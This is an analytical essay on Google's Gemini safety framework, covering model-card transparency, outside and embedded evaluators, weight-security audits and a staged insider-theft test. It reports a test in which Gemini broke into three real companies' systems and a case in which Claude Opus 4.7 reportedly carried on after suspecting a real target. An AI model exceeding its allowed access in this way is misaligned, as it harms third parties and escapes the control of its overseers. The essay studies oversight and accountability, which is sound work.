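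The dispute continued after Google published the card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". According to Fortune, he suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have decided to withhold the results until the model reached all users. Unfinished testing would be much worse than withheld results, but outsiders could not tell which was true. Google was already making the model widely available to American college students.

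Google answered that it publishes a more detailed report once per model family. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the next one will come after the general release of the 2.5 series, so people could use the model for some time before they could read the detailed evidence. If Google still follows this policy, the report on Gemini 4 Argon may be the only detailed one for Gemini 4, even if later versions are more capable.

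### What the Argon report lets a reader check

The 217-page Google report on Argon, published in October 2026, is far more useful than the card that Bankston criticised. A reader can see that Google assessed the model in every risk area and against both kinds of level. The report has sections on the threats Google considered, its efforts to draw out the model's abilities, and the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. An expert who disagrees with the conclusion can therefore look for the faulty step in the argument.

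Some results are still hard to interpret. thezvi quotes a statement in Argon's model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", and says this wording doesn't reassure him. Readers can't judge whether passing was difficult without knowing the thresholds.

Google's summary of the results does not mention any security level, so a reader who wants to check whether Google protects Argon at level 2+ would first have to find out whether Google claims to.

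Google sometimes gives security as its reason for withholding information. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, gives Google zero for not naming its main sources of new human-generated training data, which Google withholds for "safety and security reasons". This is a fair concern, because a list of suppliers could show an attacker where to plant poisoned data. But withholding the names also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well Google reviews its data for tampering, which is one of the example measures for level 2+. Google also gets zero for not describing what it pays for licensed data, but cites no security reason for that omission.

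### Who tests Gemini from outside?

Google gave earlier generations of Gemini to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, for evaluation. In 2025, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK institute or its US counterpart had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google later added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card, according to PauseAI, but gave no detail about them.

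A comment on thezvi's review of Gemini 3 makes the same complaint about that model. The reasoning is that if Google named the testers, outsiders could ask them to publicly confirm the basic facts in Google's account, and that they had found nothing alarming, even if their full reports took longer.

The access outside testers get matters as much as who they are. A tester who receives only the public version of Gemini can measure how well its safeguards work, but not what someone who stole the model could do after removing them. The framework sets no minimum for access or testing time. Outside testers examined Argon for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, but Google has made no standing promise about the conditions of outside testing.

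The US government also examines models before release. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate the most powerful models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. In June, Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models and then set up a voluntary vetting process, according to Arab News. Google gave the government early access to Argon under this process.

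Government experts may have the means to test things that a private company can't, such as whether a model reveals secret information about weapons. But Google doesn't promise in the framework to wait for their approval or to publish their findings. Because the process is voluntary, it gives the public little assurance about the next model.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential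 information and request delays.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Evaluators embedded in the company could also learn who approved a release, whether anyone objected and whether staff changed a test after seeing a bad result. Google's framework does not provide for similar access.

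Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's power, because bank examiners usually represent a regulator that can compel a bank to act. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body. Such a body could define terms that Google leaves open, such as "well-resourced", and apply the same tests to every developer. This would fit Google's argument that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them. But unless the body could also inspect companies, outsiders would still have to trust each developer's account of its own security.

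### The break-ins during a Gemini test

On 18 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), an independent company, Irregular, ran the test, and Google said the model mistook the systems for part of the test. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, explains that Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Irregular said someone had left the model's internet access on by mistake.

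Google said that the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's systems. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment and said the model was not its latest.

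Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, roughly two months after they happened. Google made nothing public until the Journal asked about them in September. Google argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays people who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because the three companies that were broken into had not invited anyone to look for flaws.

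Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said "the model acted appropriately." But Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objects in Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) that models are exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

Both have a point. Stopping was right, and Anews reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in a similar incident after suspecting that its target was real. But a developer should prevent its model from breaking in at all, even if the model then stops.

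The incident is weaker evidence that Gemini can evade oversight. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* says that the model bypassed safeguards, but there may have been few to bypass if the internet connection was already open. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests usually had internet access. If so, much of the failure came from how the companies planned the test.

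#### What the incident reveals about the framework

Google's framework covers testing mainly as a way to measure danger, but in this case the test put other companies at risk. The framework has no specific rules for containing a model while an outside firm tests it. The sandboxes in level 2+ are for untrusted inputs, and Google doesn't present them as a way to confine the model. Google promises to learn from incidents through "post-market monitoring", which most naturally refers to models already in use.

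Google has since given containment more attention. When it announced Argon on 30 September, it named stronger sandboxes as one of four priorities for its safeguards, Hindustan Times reports.

The framework did not require Google to tell the public about the incidents. Google had promised only to inform governments about models at a critical level, so it went beyond that promise when it informed the authorities. But Google alone decided that the incidents were not misalignment and did not need publicity, and outsiders could not question either decision until a newspaper discovered them.

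A fixed rule would work better. Google could promise to disclose any unauthorised access to a real company's systems within, say, 30 days, whether or not it caused harm. It could leave out the victim's name and technical details. Two days before the Journal's story, OpenAI published an incident-reporting framework along with six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment.

### Why security is harder to check

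If Google greatly understated Argon's programming ability, customers would soon notice, because they can test the model on difficult tasks. But they can't see who has access to its weights or whether anyone is watching for theft. A model's abilities also stay much the same until Google changes it, whereas security can fail at any time because one employee receives the wrong permission.

The absence of a known theft is also poor evidence that Google follows the framework. It could mean that the defences work, that no capable attacker has tried, or that someone has stolen the weights unnoticed. Google took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads of its confidential files, so an unnoticed theft is a real possibility.

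Google DeepMind says that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which authorised experts try to break in. It also uses Google's Secure AI Framework, a general approach with six elements, including automated defences and end-to-end risk assessments. Both are sensible, but Google doesn't promise to publish the test results, and the Secure AI Framework doesn't specify which attackers Google can stop.

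Even published results would need careful reading. Suppose that ten teams, each as capable as a criminal syndicate, try to steal the weights and all fail. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is:

(1 − *p*)^10

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that ten attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. By the usual statistical standard, ten failures therefore can't rule out a one-in-four chance that the next attempt will succeed. Ruling out a chance above 5% would take 59 failed attempts. RAND assumes that outside attackers in this class have a budget of up to $1 million per operation, so 59 attempts could cost $59 million. Auditors would therefore have to inspect the defences as well as attack them.

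### Audits that could help

An auditor could see confidential evidence and publish only the conclusions. Several kinds of audit would be useful, and each has a different weakness.

| Audit | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of security measures | Whether Google has the insider risk team, staff checks and other measures it claims | A measure can exist and work badly |
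| Attack exercise | Whether a team with a stated budget and amount of time could reach the weights | A failed attack is weak evidence of safety |
| Review of decisions | Who accepted a model's risk, on what evidence and over whose objections | A careful process can still lead to a bad decision |
| Review of incidents | How often defences failed and how long Google took to notice | It misses failures that nobody detected |

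An inspector can't check Google against a list of measures that level 2+ "may include", so Google would first have to provide a confidential list of the measures it says protect Argon. The inspector could then tell the public that, for example, 18 of the 20 listed measures were in place, without revealing which two were missing.

Attack exercises by outsiders have some precedent. OpenAI says experts from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. An audit of level 2+ would instead have to test the protection of the model weights.

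Outsiders can review Google's decisions partly from published documents. Barrett and colleagues examined Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including its claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They recommend that developers also give reviewers their hazard analyses and a description of the whole system.

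The most informative audit for insider theft might be a staged theft. Google could give a trusted tester the access of an ordinary engineer, protect a harmless file as large as Gemini's weights in the same way as the weights themselves, and see whether the tester could copy it out. Only a few people at Google should know about the exercise in advance. The auditor could then publish whether the copy got out and how long it took anyone to notice.
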